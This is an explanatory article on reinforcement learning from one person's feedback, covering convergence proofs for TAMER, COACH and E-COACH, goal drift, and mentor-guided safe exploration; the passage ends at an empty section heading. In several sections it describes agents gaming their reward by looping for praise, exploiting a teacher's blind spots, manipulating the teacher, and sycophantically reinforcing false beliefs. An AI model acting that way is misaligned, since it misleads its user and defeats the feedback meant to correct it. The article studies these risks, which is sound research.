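# Reinforcement learning from one person's feedback: when the agent converges on that person's goals and when it drifts

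## The setting: one teacher and one learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program or robot that acts) improves by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. A programmer normally writes the rule that computes the reward. That works for a video game, which has a score, but much less well for a task without one, such as tidying a living room. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a person watches the agent and reacts, and the agent learns from those reactions instead of from a programmed rule.

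Companies that train chatbots from human feedback pool the judgements of many people. In an older and simpler arrangement, a single teacher approves or disapproves of what the agent does, or picks the better of two attempts. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) lists agents that people have taught this way to play Tetris, cook in a simulated kitchen and control robots. The main questions are whether such an agent comes to do what its teacher intends, and whether it still does so after months of further feedback.

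### The loop and its quantities

For example, the owner of a household robot might want used cups to end up in the kitchen sink. (Start-ups have begun to test humanoid robots for home use, but experts put wider adoption years away, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, 2026.) The robot does something with a cup, and the owner presses a green button for approval (+1), a red button for disapproval (−1), or neither. A learning algorithm then slightly changes the robot's rule for choosing actions, and the robot acts again.

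OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introductory text on the key concepts of reinforcement learning, sets out the standard vocabulary for this loop. A *state* is the situation the agent is in, such as being in the living room with a cup in its gripper. An *action* is something it can do there, such as heading for the kitchen or putting the cup on the coffee table. The *policy* is the rule that gives each action its probability in each state. In this example, the untrained robot chooses each of those two actions with a probability of 50 per cent. The *reward* is the number that follows an action. Strictly, a state is a complete description of the world, while the robot's camera provides only an *observation*, which can leave out things that matter to the owner.

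The *return* is the sum of the rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. It equals r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1. Suppose the trip to the sink takes three steps and the owner presses green only at the end, so the rewards are 0, 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the return is 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81. With γ = 1, it is 1. With γ = 0, only the immediate reaction counts, so the robot gains no return by setting out. Knox and Stone call an agent with γ = 0 *myopic*.

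The *action value* Q(s, a) is the return to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The *state value* V(s) is the return to expect when the policy makes that choice too, so it is the average of the Q values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action. Say that the coffee table earns nothing and ends the episode, and that the robot always finishes a trip it has begun. Then, with γ = 0.9, Q is 0.81 for the kitchen and 0 for the table, and the untrained robot's V is 0.405. The *advantage*, A = Q − V, measures how much better an action is than the policy's own average: +0.405 for the kitchen, −0.405 for the table. As training shifts the policy towards the kitchen, Q stays where it was and the advantage melts away:

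| How often the policy heads for the kitchen | V | Q (kitchen) | A (kitchen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.405 | 0.81 | 0.405 |
| 90% | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.081 |
| 100% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |

Carrying the cup to the kitchen is still just as useful, but it is no longer an improvement, so an owner who presses green to mark progress will press it less and less for the same action. An owner who presses green for good behaviour will keep pressing it. Both use the same button, and an algorithm that mistakes one kind of owner for the other will learn the wrong thing.

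### Feedback and the reward model

Button presses are *evaluative feedback*, in which the teacher judges one piece of behaviour. They need some interpretation because people react late. Knox and Stone's software divides each press among the last few steps, using an estimate of human reaction time. In a *preference comparison*, the teacher watches two pieces of behaviour, such as two short clips of the robot at work, and picks the better one. A standard formula links the difference in return between the clips to the probability of her choice.

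Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrast judgments of single clips with comparisons between two clips. A single clip comes with no fixed reference point, so the teacher must choose one and use it consistently. In practice, the teacher tends to judge the clip implicitly against the agent's current policy. In a comparison, each clip serves as the baseline for the other, but the teacher's answer provides little information, at most one bit per pair.

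Teachers also give feedback without meaning to. *Deep Personalization* (2026), which is about training a software agent for one user, counts the user's edit to the agent's draft or dismissal of its suggestion as evidence about whether the agent met the user's needs. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, train a personal assistant on its user's replies. A second language model reads each reply and casts votes of +1, −1 or 0 on what the assistant did just before, and the majority vote becomes the reward. This scheme counts a repeated question as dissatisfaction, although the user will sometimes be asking out of curiosity.

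Learning algorithms often need far more trials than a teacher could watch. Leike, Krueger and colleagues, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, mention agents that take weeks of real time to learn an Atari game. The usual remedy is a *reward model*, a learned function that predicts how the teacher would judge a behaviour. She judges a sample of behaviour, the model is fitted to her judgements, and the agent trains on the model's predictions while she goes on judging. Leike and colleagues describe this as separating what to achieve from how to achieve it. This separation lets her teach things she could not do herself, provided she can recognise a good result. However, the agent now maximises a prediction of her judgements, and that prediction is least reliable for situations she has never judged.

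### The learning objective and the intended goal

Knox and Stone distinguish two standards of success. The *learning objective*, chosen by the agent's designer, is the quantity that the algorithm is designed to maximise, such as the discounted sum of the teacher's rewards. The *intended goal* (they write "task objective") is what the teacher wants done, and the agent has no direct access to it. An agent can therefore do very well on the learning objective while doing badly on the intended goal.

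Their example is a robot that learns to come to its trainer. She rewards every action that fits the goal and gives no reward for the rest. Suppose the robot starts five steps away, each step towards her earns +1, every other action earns 0, and the lesson ends on arrival. A myopic robot takes the rewarded step each time and arrives after five. With the same feedback but a discount factor of 0.99, walking straight to her yields a return of about 4.9, while stepping forward and back forever earns alternating rewards of 1 and 0, for a return of about 50. The better the robot maximises its return, the more likely it is to keep looping instead of reaching her. A loop like this, which earns net positive reward on every round and competes with finishing the task, is called a *positive circuit*.

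The problem comes from combining that style of feedback with that learning objective, not from a mistake in any single press. The arithmetic depends on her praising every forward step forever, and a real person might well stop. Experiments are needed to find out how teachers actually behave.

Setting γ to 0 also has a drawback. A myopic agent learns which action to take in each place but nothing about the destination, so the teacher has to micromanage it. If the usual path is blocked, the agent has no goal from which to work out another. Knox and Stone think the great attraction of higher discount factors is that the teacher can convey the goal and leave the route to the agent, which may find a better one than she knows.

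### What "it converges" can mean

In the weakest sense, an agent has converged when its policy stops changing. This may happen because the agent has nothing left to learn, because the owner has stopped using the feedback buttons, or because the algorithm shrinks its updates on a schedule. A robot that reliably leaves every cup on the coffee table has converged in this sense.

Saying that the policy *maximises the feedback* is a stronger claim. Knox and Stone call such a policy "MDP optimal", after the Markov decision process, the mathematical model that holds the states, actions and rewards. Leike and colleagues note that a trained policy can fall short of this because rewards may be too sparse, training may stall, or the agent may explore too little. For example, a robot that has never tried the kitchen cannot learn that it would get a green button there.

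The owner cares whether the policy *achieves the intended goal*, or is "task optimal" in Knox and Stone's terms. Their main experiments isolate this last step. They used a maze of only 30 states and had the agent recompute the value of every state about 40 times between moves, so that it maximised its learning objective almost perfectly throughout. When such an agent failed at the task, the cause had to be the objective rather than poor optimisation.

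Using a reward model adds another possible source of error. Leike and colleagues note that a large enough model can learn the correct reward function, given unlimited data from the right situations. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a case where it cannot, because the teacher's judgement depends on details that the observations lack. Suppose the owner wants cups cleared away unless a guest is still drinking, and the camera cannot tell full cups from empty ones. Her verdicts will then appear random in the model's data, and a thousand more will only improve its estimate of the average of two different rules.

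These claims can't be ordered so that the top one implies the rest. The myopic robot reaches its trainer without maximising her long-run praise, and a robot that keeps switching between two equally good routes does its job even though its policy never settles. A proof that a policy settles or maximises feedback therefore supports a conclusion about the goal only when combined with an assumption about how the teacher's feedback relates to what she wants.

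### Where drift comes from

Suppose the robot did converge on its owner's goals, and she was content in May but no longer by October. Drift, the growing gap between an agent's behaviour and the intended goal, can start with the agent, the teacher or the circumstances.

*The agent* changes when further training moves its policy towards behaviour that scores higher but is worse for her. For example, the robot may learn that she doesn't press the red button for cups behind the sofa.

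*The teacher* changes when she buys a dishwasher, raises her standards or gets careless with the feedback buttons. The robot still does what it did in May, which is now wrong. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent designed for this case. It keeps an explicit memory of its user's preferences, asks before acting when a request is ambiguous, and revises the memory when later feedback contradicts it. On the paper's benchmarks, it adapted faster to changed preferences than agents that had no memory or that used only one of the two feedback channels, answers before acting and feedback afterwards.

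*The circumstances* change when the owner and the policy stay the same but the home does not. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) offers a clean case because it fixed the preference in advance: a robot arm carrying coffee should keep away from electronic devices. The study then changed the objects on the table between five rounds of plain-language corrections. A correction could fix the behaviour at once, but the next table would expose a new error. A rival method that could only add features to its description of the task got worse with more corrections, because it accumulated irrelevant features. The new method, which could also widen "laptop" to "electronics" and drop irrelevant features, did not get worse. The same pattern appeared with corrections typed by 12 participants. The rival method's decline came from the agent as well as the circumstances,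 because the new tables revealed what the agent had mislearned from the old ones.

The sources can also reinforce one another. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) notes that personalised recommendations influence what a user later prefers. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) proposes a mechanism for one user and one language model, in which the system favours patterns that keep the user engaged and the user's reactions sharpen those patterns. This framework is theoretical, with experiments still to follow. The distinction between sources matters because the remedies differ. Fresh feedback is the right remedy when the owner gets a new dishwasher, but the wrong one when the robot puts cups behind the sofa, because the owner's button presses taught it to put them there.

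### One teacher instead of many

An agent with a single teacher doesn't have to reconcile different people's wishes, though the teacher's own wishes may still conflict from one day to the next. If one household wants cups in the sink and the neighbours want them in the dishwasher, a reward model that learns from both may end up with a compromise that suits neither. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) start from this difficulty in *From Correctness to Preference*, where they note that the same request may call for different plans and tools depending on who makes it, and that one generic reward cannot express this. Leike and colleagues leave the question of whose preferences should count outside their scope and address the alignment of a single agent with a single user.

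But feedback from one person is scarce. *Code as Agent Harness* describes the feedback that personalised agents receive as often sparse, delayed and ambiguous. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of this scarcity with three simulated users, each played by a language model: a student who wanted homework that did not look machine-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a schoolteacher who wanted friendly comments. An assistant that learned from one user alone needed an average of 15.0 sessions before its opening reply suited that user three times in a row. When all three users trained a shared model, the average fell to 10.3.

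Two commercial-style alternatives, which store notes about the user instead of retraining the model, needed about 15 sessions whether feedback was pooled or came from one teacher. Reinforcement learning therefore had a clear lead with pooled feedback but almost none with a single teacher. However, these users' feedback was easy to pool, because each user had a separate task, so their preferences could not conflict, and the preferences were shallow. The teaching assistant, for example, counted anything shorter than 100 tokens (word fragments) as insufficiently detailed.

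Designers can make up for scarce feedback with knowledge of what people generally want. In the coffee robot's case, a language model used such knowledge to infer from a remark about a laptop that the user cared about electronics. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* notes that this works for widely held preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones, which only the individual teacher can supply.

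Relying on one teacher also leaves more errors in the feedback. If five people judge independently and each is wrong 20 per cent of the time, their majority is wrong about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a lone teacher. She can reduce accidental errors by judging the same thing repeatedly, but not consistent ones. If she can't see the mess behind the sofa from her chair, she will approve the room all ten times she judges it. A majority judgement has blind spots too, but only those that most of the group share.

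The agent can also adapt to those blind spots. Kaufmann and colleagues report concerns from the debate about human feedback that an agent may have an incentive to manipulate its teacher into giving feedback that is easier to satisfy, and that it may learn to exploit errors in her judgement. An agent with one teacher only has to fit her particular habits and beliefs, rather than find behaviour that most of a group of judges would accept. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026) describes this risk for a language model that treats past approval as a signal to agree. If the user approves of agreement, the model could agree more and, over repeated conversations, reinforce her existing views, including the false ones. The paper recommends that such systems never take a user's approval as evidence that an answer is correct.

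## Convergence proofs for agents taught by approval and disapproval

A proof that an agent trained by button presses will converge on its teacher's goal needs an assumption about what a press means. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, consider three possibilities. Under *reward feedback*, the teacher scores only the action's immediate result and leaves the agent to add up future rewards. Under *policy feedback*, she gives 1 if the action is the one she would have chosen and 0 if it isn't. Under *advantage feedback*, she scores how much better or worse the action is than the agent's recent behavior. A designer seldom knows which kind of feedback a teacher will give, and the algorithms TAMER and COACH are based on different assumptions about it.

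### TAMER and COACH

Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, treat a press as the teacher's complete judgment of an action. Their program learns a function that predicts her reaction to each action in each state. After a press, it corrects the function in proportion to the difference between the predicted and actual reaction. At every step it takes the action with the highest prediction. It never adds up future rewards, so it is myopic (γ = 0). This is sensible if the teacher has already looked ahead. For example, an owner who presses green as the robot sets out for the kitchen is already thinking of the sink, so the robot doesn't need to work out why the trip is a good idea.

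With this method, the robot can unlearn an action she still approves of if she starts rewarding it less. Suppose that in the first week she rewards the robot for heading to the kitchen with five quick presses, which the program adds up to +5, and for waiting beside a guest's chair with three. By the second month the kitchen trip is routine and earns a single press. The predicted reward for the trip falls from 5 towards 1, and once it drops below 3 the robot waits by the chair instead, even though she approved of every trip. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, deliberately produced this kind of unlearning in a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot.

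Their own algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), has no model of the teacher at all and feeds each press straight into the policy. The policy's action probabilities depend on a set of adjustable numbers θ, and after each press the program changes them by

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here f is the press, α is a small learning rate, π(s, a) is the probability that the policy gave to the action just taken, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction to move θ to raise that probability. A green press makes the action more likely, a red press makes it less likely, and no press leaves the policy unchanged. Without the division by π(s, a), the probabilities of common actions would change more just because the agent takes those actions often.

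If f equals the advantage, this rule climbs towards a higher return. The argument uses the policy gradient theorem, a standard result that gives the slope of the expected return ρ:

∇ρ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(s, a) Q(s, a)

The weight d(s) measures how often the agent visits state s, with later visits counting for less. The rest is short:

1. In state s the agent takes action a with probability π(s, a), so its average update there is Σₐ π(s, a) · f · ∇π(s, a)/π(s, a). The probabilities cancel and leave Σₐ ∇π(s, a) f.
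2. Putting in f = Q(s, a) − V(s) gives Σₐ ∇π(s, a) Q(s, a) − V(s) Σₐ ∇π(s, a).
3. The action probabilities add up to 1 whatever θ is, so their changes add up to 0 and the term with V(s) disappears.
4. What remains, averaged over the states the agent visits, is ∇ρ.

We can check this with the cup robot. Let a single number θ set its probability p of heading for the kitchen, through the S-shaped curve p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), whose slope is p(1 − p). At p = 0.5, the advantages are +0.405 for the kitchen and −0.405 for the coffee table. If the robot heads for the kitchen, the rule raises θ by α × 0.5 × 0.405 = 0.2025α. If it heads for the table, the person presses red, and the rule raises θ by α × (−0.5) × (−0.405), which is also 0.2025α. The robot's return is 0.81p, and its slope with respect to θ is 0.81 × 0.25 = 0.2025, so both updates equal α times the slope of the return.

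Fading praise does not undo a learned habit, because the updates shrink as the advantage does. The rule also works when a teacher praises a half-good action at first and scolds it later. For example, putting a cup on the kitchen counter has a positive advantage if the robot used to leave cups on the floor, but a negative one once it reliably uses the sink. MacGlashan and colleagues call this kind of feedback "policy shaping" and regard it as useful because it always gives the learner a direction in which to improve.

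### E-COACH and the discount factor

Shah and colleagues noticed that COACH leaves out the discounting that the policy gradient theorem needs. The theorem's weight d(s) discounts later visits, but COACH gives a press at step ten the same weight as a press at step zero. Their variant, E-COACH (episodic COACH), multiplies the update at step t of an episode by γᵗ. It also keeps a running total of ∇π/π over all actions so far in the episode, known as an *eligibility trace*, and applies each press to the whole total, so a press at the sink strengthens every action in the trip so far.

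An example with five states in a row shows the effect a missing discount can have. The agent starts in the middle. Going left brings a reward of 4 and then 10, while going right brings 10 at once and nothing afterwards. With a discount factor of γ, left is worth 4 + 10γ and right is worth 10, so the two are equal at γ = 0.6. The agent should go left if γ = 0.9, for 13 against 10, but right if γ = 0.5, for 10 against 9.

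COACH behaves as if γ were 1, so under reward feedback it goes left in both cases. TAMER uses only the next number, so it goes right in both. Each is correct for one kind of teacher and can't detect the other kind. It is less clear how much this matters. Owners don't think in terms of γ, so the designer has to guess a value, and near 0.6 a small error in the guess changes which route the agent takes. But the two routes are worth about the same near 0.6, so taking the wrong one loses little value.

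### Four theorems

Shah and colleagues prove that E-COACH "converges" under all three kinds of feedback, but the word covers two rather different results.

For reward feedback (Theorem 1), the proof reorders the sum of updates. Each reward applies to all the actions before it, so each action's term in the sum is multiplied by the total discounted reward that came after it. The average of that total is Q, so the expected update is the same as that of REINFORCE, an established policy-gradient algorithm. E-COACH therefore converges as such algorithms are known to, at a local optimum or a saddle point, where the slope of the return is zero.

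In the advantage case (Theorem 4), the trace also credits an action with the advantages of later actions. These extra terms average out because the agent draws its later actions from its own policy, and their expected advantage relative to that policy is exactly 0. Only the action's own advantage remains, and the rest of the proof is the same as for COACH.

Policy feedback needs a detour, because a stream of ones and zeros isn't the reward of the task that the teacher cares about. Shah and colleagues imagine two tasks with the same states and actions. In the first, the reward is whatever the teacher really values. In the second, it is her feedback. Theorem 2 states that if every optimal policy for the second task is also optimal for the first, then an agent trained on the feedback satisfies

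0 ≤ V* − V ≤ Wδ

V* is the best return available in the real task, and V is the return the trained agent gets there. W is the size of the return at stake. δ is the distance between the trained policy and an optimal one, measured as the difference in their action probabilities in each state, summed over the states the optimal policy visits, with later visits discounted. The proof replaces the trained policy with the optimal one, one time step at a time. Each replacement raises the return by at most W times the difference in probabilities at that step, so the total gain, V* − V, is at most Wδ.

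In an endless task with γ = 0.9, the discounted visits add up to 10. A policy that picks one wrong action 1 per cent of the time differs from the optimum by 0.02 in every state (0.01 too little on the right action, 0.01 too much on the wrong one), so δ = 0.2 and the loss is at most 0.2W. At γ = 0.99, the visits add up to 100, δ becomes 2, and the bound on the loss rises to 2W, which is no constraint if returns can't be negative.

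W also needs a broader definition than the one in the paper, where Shah and colleagues compute it from returns at the starting state. Suppose a robot starts twenty steps from the sink, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 on arrival. Its best return is only 0.135 at the start, but 1 when it is one step from the sink. If it fumbles that last step one time in ten, it loses 0.0135 on average, while Wδ with W = 0.135 is less than 0.004. The inequality holds if W is instead the largest value in any state.

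Theorem 3 then applies the bound to policy feedback. A policy that always agrees with the teacher earns a reward of 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 1 + γ + γ² + …, the largest possible. Any disagreement removes a term, so the policy that maximizes this total is the one the teacher has in mind.

### How the older algorithms compare

Q-learning, a standard algorithm from 1989, keeps an estimate of Q for every state and action. After each step it moves the estimate towards f + γV, where V is its current estimate for the state it just reached. The table compares it with the others and lists the conditions for each result.

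| | Reward feedback | Policy feedback | Advantage feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-COACH | Proof: local optimum or saddle point | Proof, given a near-optimal policy and praise that never stops | Proof: local optimum or saddle point |
| COACH | Settles, but as if γ were 1 | Settles, but as if γ were 1 | Argument for a local optimum |
| TAMER | Fails when the future matters | Works if the agent tries enough actions | Unproved |
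| Q-learning | Proof: optimal policy | Optimal, given praise that never stops | Unproved |

COACH escapes its own flaw under advantage feedback because the teacher has already done the discounting when she settles on her number.

Convergence is unproved in two cells, for different reasons. The best action always has the highest advantage, so TAMER would choose well if its predictions kept up with the teacher's changing numbers. They may not, because an action that was highly praised when the robot was a clumsy beginner keeps its high prediction until the robot tries it again. In Q-learning, each change in the policy changes the reward, which changes the policy again, and nobody has shown that the two eventually settle. Shah and colleagues conjecture that they would if the learning rate were lowered carefully.

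They also ran the algorithms on a 10-by-10 grid with computer-generated feedback, in ten runs of 150 episodes each. E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three kinds of feedback. TAMER did badly with reward feedback and struggled with advantage feedback, although it has handled advantage feedback well in other experiments. The feedback was perfect by design, so the runs illustrate the theorems but provide no evidence about feedback from people.

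### Two gaps in the argument

Theorem 2 assumes that E-COACH ends up with a near-optimal policy. Shah and colleagues cite Theorem 1 in support, but that theorem guarantees only that E-COACH reaches a point where the slope is zero, which can be far from the optimum.

If a robot passes two doorways that look identical to its camera, a single probability p of turning right governs both. Two right turns lead to the kitchen sink, worth 2 to the owner. Two left turns lead to the bathroom basin, worth 1, and one of each leads into a cupboard, worth 0. Without discounting, the expected return is 2p² + (1 − p)², and its slope is 6p − 2. If the robot starts out turning right less than a third of the time, the slope is negative, so even entirely correct feedback trains it to turn left, and it settles on the bathroom. Shah and colleagues cite work on policy-gradient methods that can escape saddle points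 after minor modifications, but always turning left is a local optimum, which small steps don't escape.

The bound is still correct as a conditional statement. If a policy is near the optimum for the owner's feedback, it is also near the optimum for her goal. Whether training reaches such a policy depends on where the robot starts and on which situations its policy can distinguish.

The second gap is in Theorem 3. The sum 1 + γ + γ² + … has infinitely many terms, so the proof assumes that the teacher keeps giving rewards of 1 after the robot reaches the goal. Many tasks end at the goal, and in those the positive circuit returns. The robot that should come to its trainer can earn more by stepping back and forth. From one step away, arriving earns 1, while the loop earns γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ/(1 − γ²), which exceeds 1 when γ is above about 0.618. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from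 Human Reward*, attribute the problem to people's bias towards positive reward.

The theorem holds for tasks that continue after the robot reaches its trainer, where it earns 1 at each step. Knox and Stone, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, call tasks without an end "continuing" rather than "episodic". Scoring disagreement as −1 instead of 0 also removes this particular loop, because the −1 for each step back cancels the 1 for a step forward. Other loops remain, since a round trip still earns a positive total if one wrong move undoes four right ones. Shah and colleagues' agents did learn under policy feedback in the grid, so the loop isn't inevitable in practice, as an agent has to stumble on it before it can prefer it.

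### What the teacher has to supply

All four theorems require *consistent feedback*, meaning that the teacher's number follows the stated formula at every step. COACH's basic rule needs less, because its derivation uses only the average of her presses. If she hits the wrong button at random one time in five, the average press is 0.8A − 0.2A = 0.6A, so the robot on average follows the same gradient at 60 per cent of the speed.

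A designer can also build the error rate into the algorithm. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes one such method, Advise, which counts how many more "right" than "wrong" labels an action has received and uses the difference to calculate the probability that the action is correct. If the teacher is right 80 per cent of the time, that probability is 80 per cent with a lead of one label, 94 per cent with a lead of two and 98.5 per cent with a lead of three. But the calculations for Advise and COACH both treat errors as independent. If the teacher never notices cups behind the sofa, each approval makes Advise more certain of the mistake, and COACH learns the wrong behaviour without slowing down.

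To give advantage feedback, a teacher has to judge the agent's current policy. MacGlashan and colleagues remark that she would have to "peer inside" the learner to know that policy, and that in practice she estimates it by watching. Their virtual-dog study found that people's reactions to the same step depend on how the dog behaved before, so they make some such estimate.

The owner's feedback doesn't have to equal the true advantage, because step 3 of the derivation removes any error that is the same for all actions in a state. Suppose the robot now heads for the kitchen 90 per cent of the time, but the owner still thinks it does so 50 per cent of the time, as it did last month. She gives +0.405 for the kitchen, where the true advantage is +0.081, and −0.405 for the table, where it is −0.729. Both numbers are too high by 0.324, so her outdated view of the robot doesn't change the result.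 Neither would being too positive by the same amount about every action.

Errors in Q are more serious. If she praises the robot for setting out because she assumes it will arrive, but it drops half the cups on the way, she rates the trip too highly compared with the table. The hard part of judging the robot's policy is that she must know what it will do next.

Excess praise causes more problems for E-COACH than for COACH. The trace that lets E-COACH learn from reward feedback also passes any excess praise back to all earlier actions. A constant bonus per step therefore rewards whatever makes the episode longer, and the agent again has an incentive to loop in front of the trainer. Zhang and colleagues write in their survey that, in general, convergence depends critically on whether the actual feedback is of the kind the algorithm assumes. The simplest theorem covers one-step rewards, but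 Shah and colleagues themselves cite behavioural evidence that people don't typically give feedback of this kind.

The last requirement is *free exploration*. The slope in the cup example is 0.81p(1 − p), which is about 0.2 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.0008 at p = 0.001. TAMER and Q-learning also learn slowly when the robot rarely tries the kitchen. The usual solution is to let the agent try everything, which is acceptable when it only breaks a few cups but not when it performs surgery.

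### Mistakes that cannot be undone

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two actions and two possible worlds. In the first world, action a earns 1 in every round, but taking action b even once leads to a state that earns 0 forever. In the second, the actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in must do terribly in at least one of them, whatever its algorithm. Kosoy calls the zero state a *trap*, meaning a state that, once entered, makes the agent's *regret* (its shortfall against the best policy) grow in proportion to time. Algorithms with guarantees for a wide range of environments keep exploring, so they eventually enter every trap they come across. Their proofs assume either that there are no traps or that the agent returns to the start after each episode.

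The agent can avoid the choice with help from a person. In the work below, she acts as a mentor who shows what she would do or takes over for a step, instead of pressing buttons. The agent's goal then comes from a separate reward rather than from her feedback. Kosoy's agent knows its reward function, and the agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) observes rewards from its environment. In both cases the mentor provides safety and some guidance, but her help doesn't correct a reward that misstates the intended goal.

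**Delegation.** Kosoy's agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each a guess about both how the world works and how the advisor behaves. Periodically, it picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe and the agent takes it. Otherwise, it lets the advisor act and watches.

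The check works because Kosoy requires the advisor to be "ε-sane", meaning that the advisor never takes an action that destroys long-run value and, in every state, has a probability greater than ε of taking an optimal action. Even if the advisor is otherwise mediocre, the agent's return approaches the best possible return, not merely the advisor's, as γ approaches 1. Making the effective time horizon, 1/(1 − γ), 10,000 times longer cuts the average regret to a tenth and multiplies the number of delegations by only ten.

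The constants grow with the 1.5th power of the number of hypotheses. The theorem also requires the true hypothesis to be among those considered, and the sets of states and actions to be finite. It doesn't cover an advisor who falls into a trap once in a thousand times, because she isn't sane in the theorem's sense.

**Pessimism.** Cohen and Hutter drop the finite lists. Their agent keeps its most probable world-models, enough for their combined probability to reach β, say 95 per cent. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result among these models. It defers to the mentor if a randomly drawn guess about her policy has a clearly higher expected value than that worst case, or if every policy has a worst case of 0.

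In the limit, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to zero. The proof gives no rate of convergence, so it doesn't show how many questions the agent will need to ask. The mentor's policy can be almost anything, as long as the agent's set of possible policies includes it.

The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened, such as a fire in the flat. With high probability, the agent will never be the first to cause such an event, even if nobody has described it to the agent. The proof uses a model identical to the real world except that rewards drop to 0 forever once the event occurs. Until there is a fire, this model fits the evidence as well as the true one does, so it stays among the top models, and under the worst-case rule any policy that starts a fire is worth 0. The agent's set includes this model only if the event is simple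 enough to compute.

The probability of success is at least 1 − (1 − β)/w, where w is the weight the agent initially gave the twin. If w = 0.001, an agent with pessimism β = 0.95 gets no guarantee, while one with β = 0.99999 succeeds with a probability of at least 99 per cent. The theorem also does not rule out the mentor starting the fire herself.

Such an agent doesn't end up copying its mentor. Cohen and Hutter describe a mentor who flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns 1/2. The agent picks heads more than half the time over the long run, however pessimistic it is. This improves on the mentor's choices if the reward captures what she wants, but it is drift if she had a reason for using the coin that the reward leaves out.

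**Asking when a situation is unfamiliar.** Both approaches reason over explicit models of the world, which Cohen and Hutter concede is intractable in general. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the models with a measure of how similar situations are. The agent never sees a reward. In each situation, it either acts or asks the mentor what she would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to keep the product of these probabilities close to the mentor's.

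Plaut and colleagues' key assumption, *local generalisation*, is that the mentor's answer for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, with the loss at most L times the distance between them. They prove that, even under this assumption, an agent that asks for help in a vanishing share of steps can still be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would. For the proof, they divide the range of situations into many small sections and pick the safe action in each by coin flip, so an answer in one section gives no information about the next.

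With 10,000 sections, L = 1 and a million steps, a wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. But an agent that has asked 1,000 questions knows at most a tenth of the sections and makes about 450,000 wrong guesses. Its chance of completing all the steps safely is roughly 1 in 77,000.

An algorithm can avoid this problem if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn from examples (a class of finite Littlestone dimension, or of finite VC dimension if situations arrive with enough randomness). The algorithm keeps a weighted set of candidate policies and lowers the weight of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. It follows the candidates in familiar situations and asks the mentor for help when the current situation is too far from any in which she recommended the proposed action. Mistakes are rare because the algorithm follows the weighted candidates,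 and the distance check limits the harm from each mistake. As the planned run gets longer, the total extra risk of catastrophe and the share of steps on which the algorithm asks for help both go to zero.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the result on avoiding catastrophe to an agent that must also earn a high reward, in a world with traps and no resets. They compare the agent's reward with what the mentor would have earned by acting from the start, so if the agent enters a trap on the first day, all the reward it loses afterward counts against it. Cohen and Hutter's performance result doesn't count this loss, because it compares the agent and mentor from wherever the agent has ended up, and in a trap both do equally badly.

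In the 2025 theorem the average shortfall per step goes to zero, and so does the share of steps with a question. But both shrink very slowly if it takes many numbers to describe a situation. With n such numbers, the bound on the share of questions over a run of T steps falls as T^(−1/(2n+2)). Leaving out constants, that comes to:

| Numbers needed to describe a situation (n) | Share of steps with a question, in a run of a million | Length of run at which the share is 1% |
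|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ steps |
| 3 | 18% | 10¹⁶ steps |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ steps |

A household robot's camera image contains thousands of numbers. The algorithm's figures are upper limits, and Plaut and colleagues expect that recorded examples would improve them considerably, since the agent wouldn't have to cover the whole space with questions. They say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also requires the agent to observe each situation completely and measure without error how unfamiliar it is. Such error-free measurement remains a major open problem.

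Unlike Kosoy's advisor, the mentor here may be unsafe or unskilled and the theorem still applies, but the agent then becomes about as unsafe and unskilled as she is. She has to answer whenever the agent asks, which is more than half the time in the bottom row of the table, and her answers have to come from one fixed policy throughout.

That last condition matters for drift because the robot may not detect a change in the owner's wishes. If she buys a dishwasher in October, the living room still looks as it did in May, so the distance check finds nothing unfamiliar and the robot keeps going to the sink. The algorithm also asks some questions at random moments, and her new answers would slowly shift the weights. But the longer the planned run, the rarer these questions are, and no theorem here gives how long the robot would keep serving the wishes she had in May.

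## What comparisons between behaviours reveal about a person's goals

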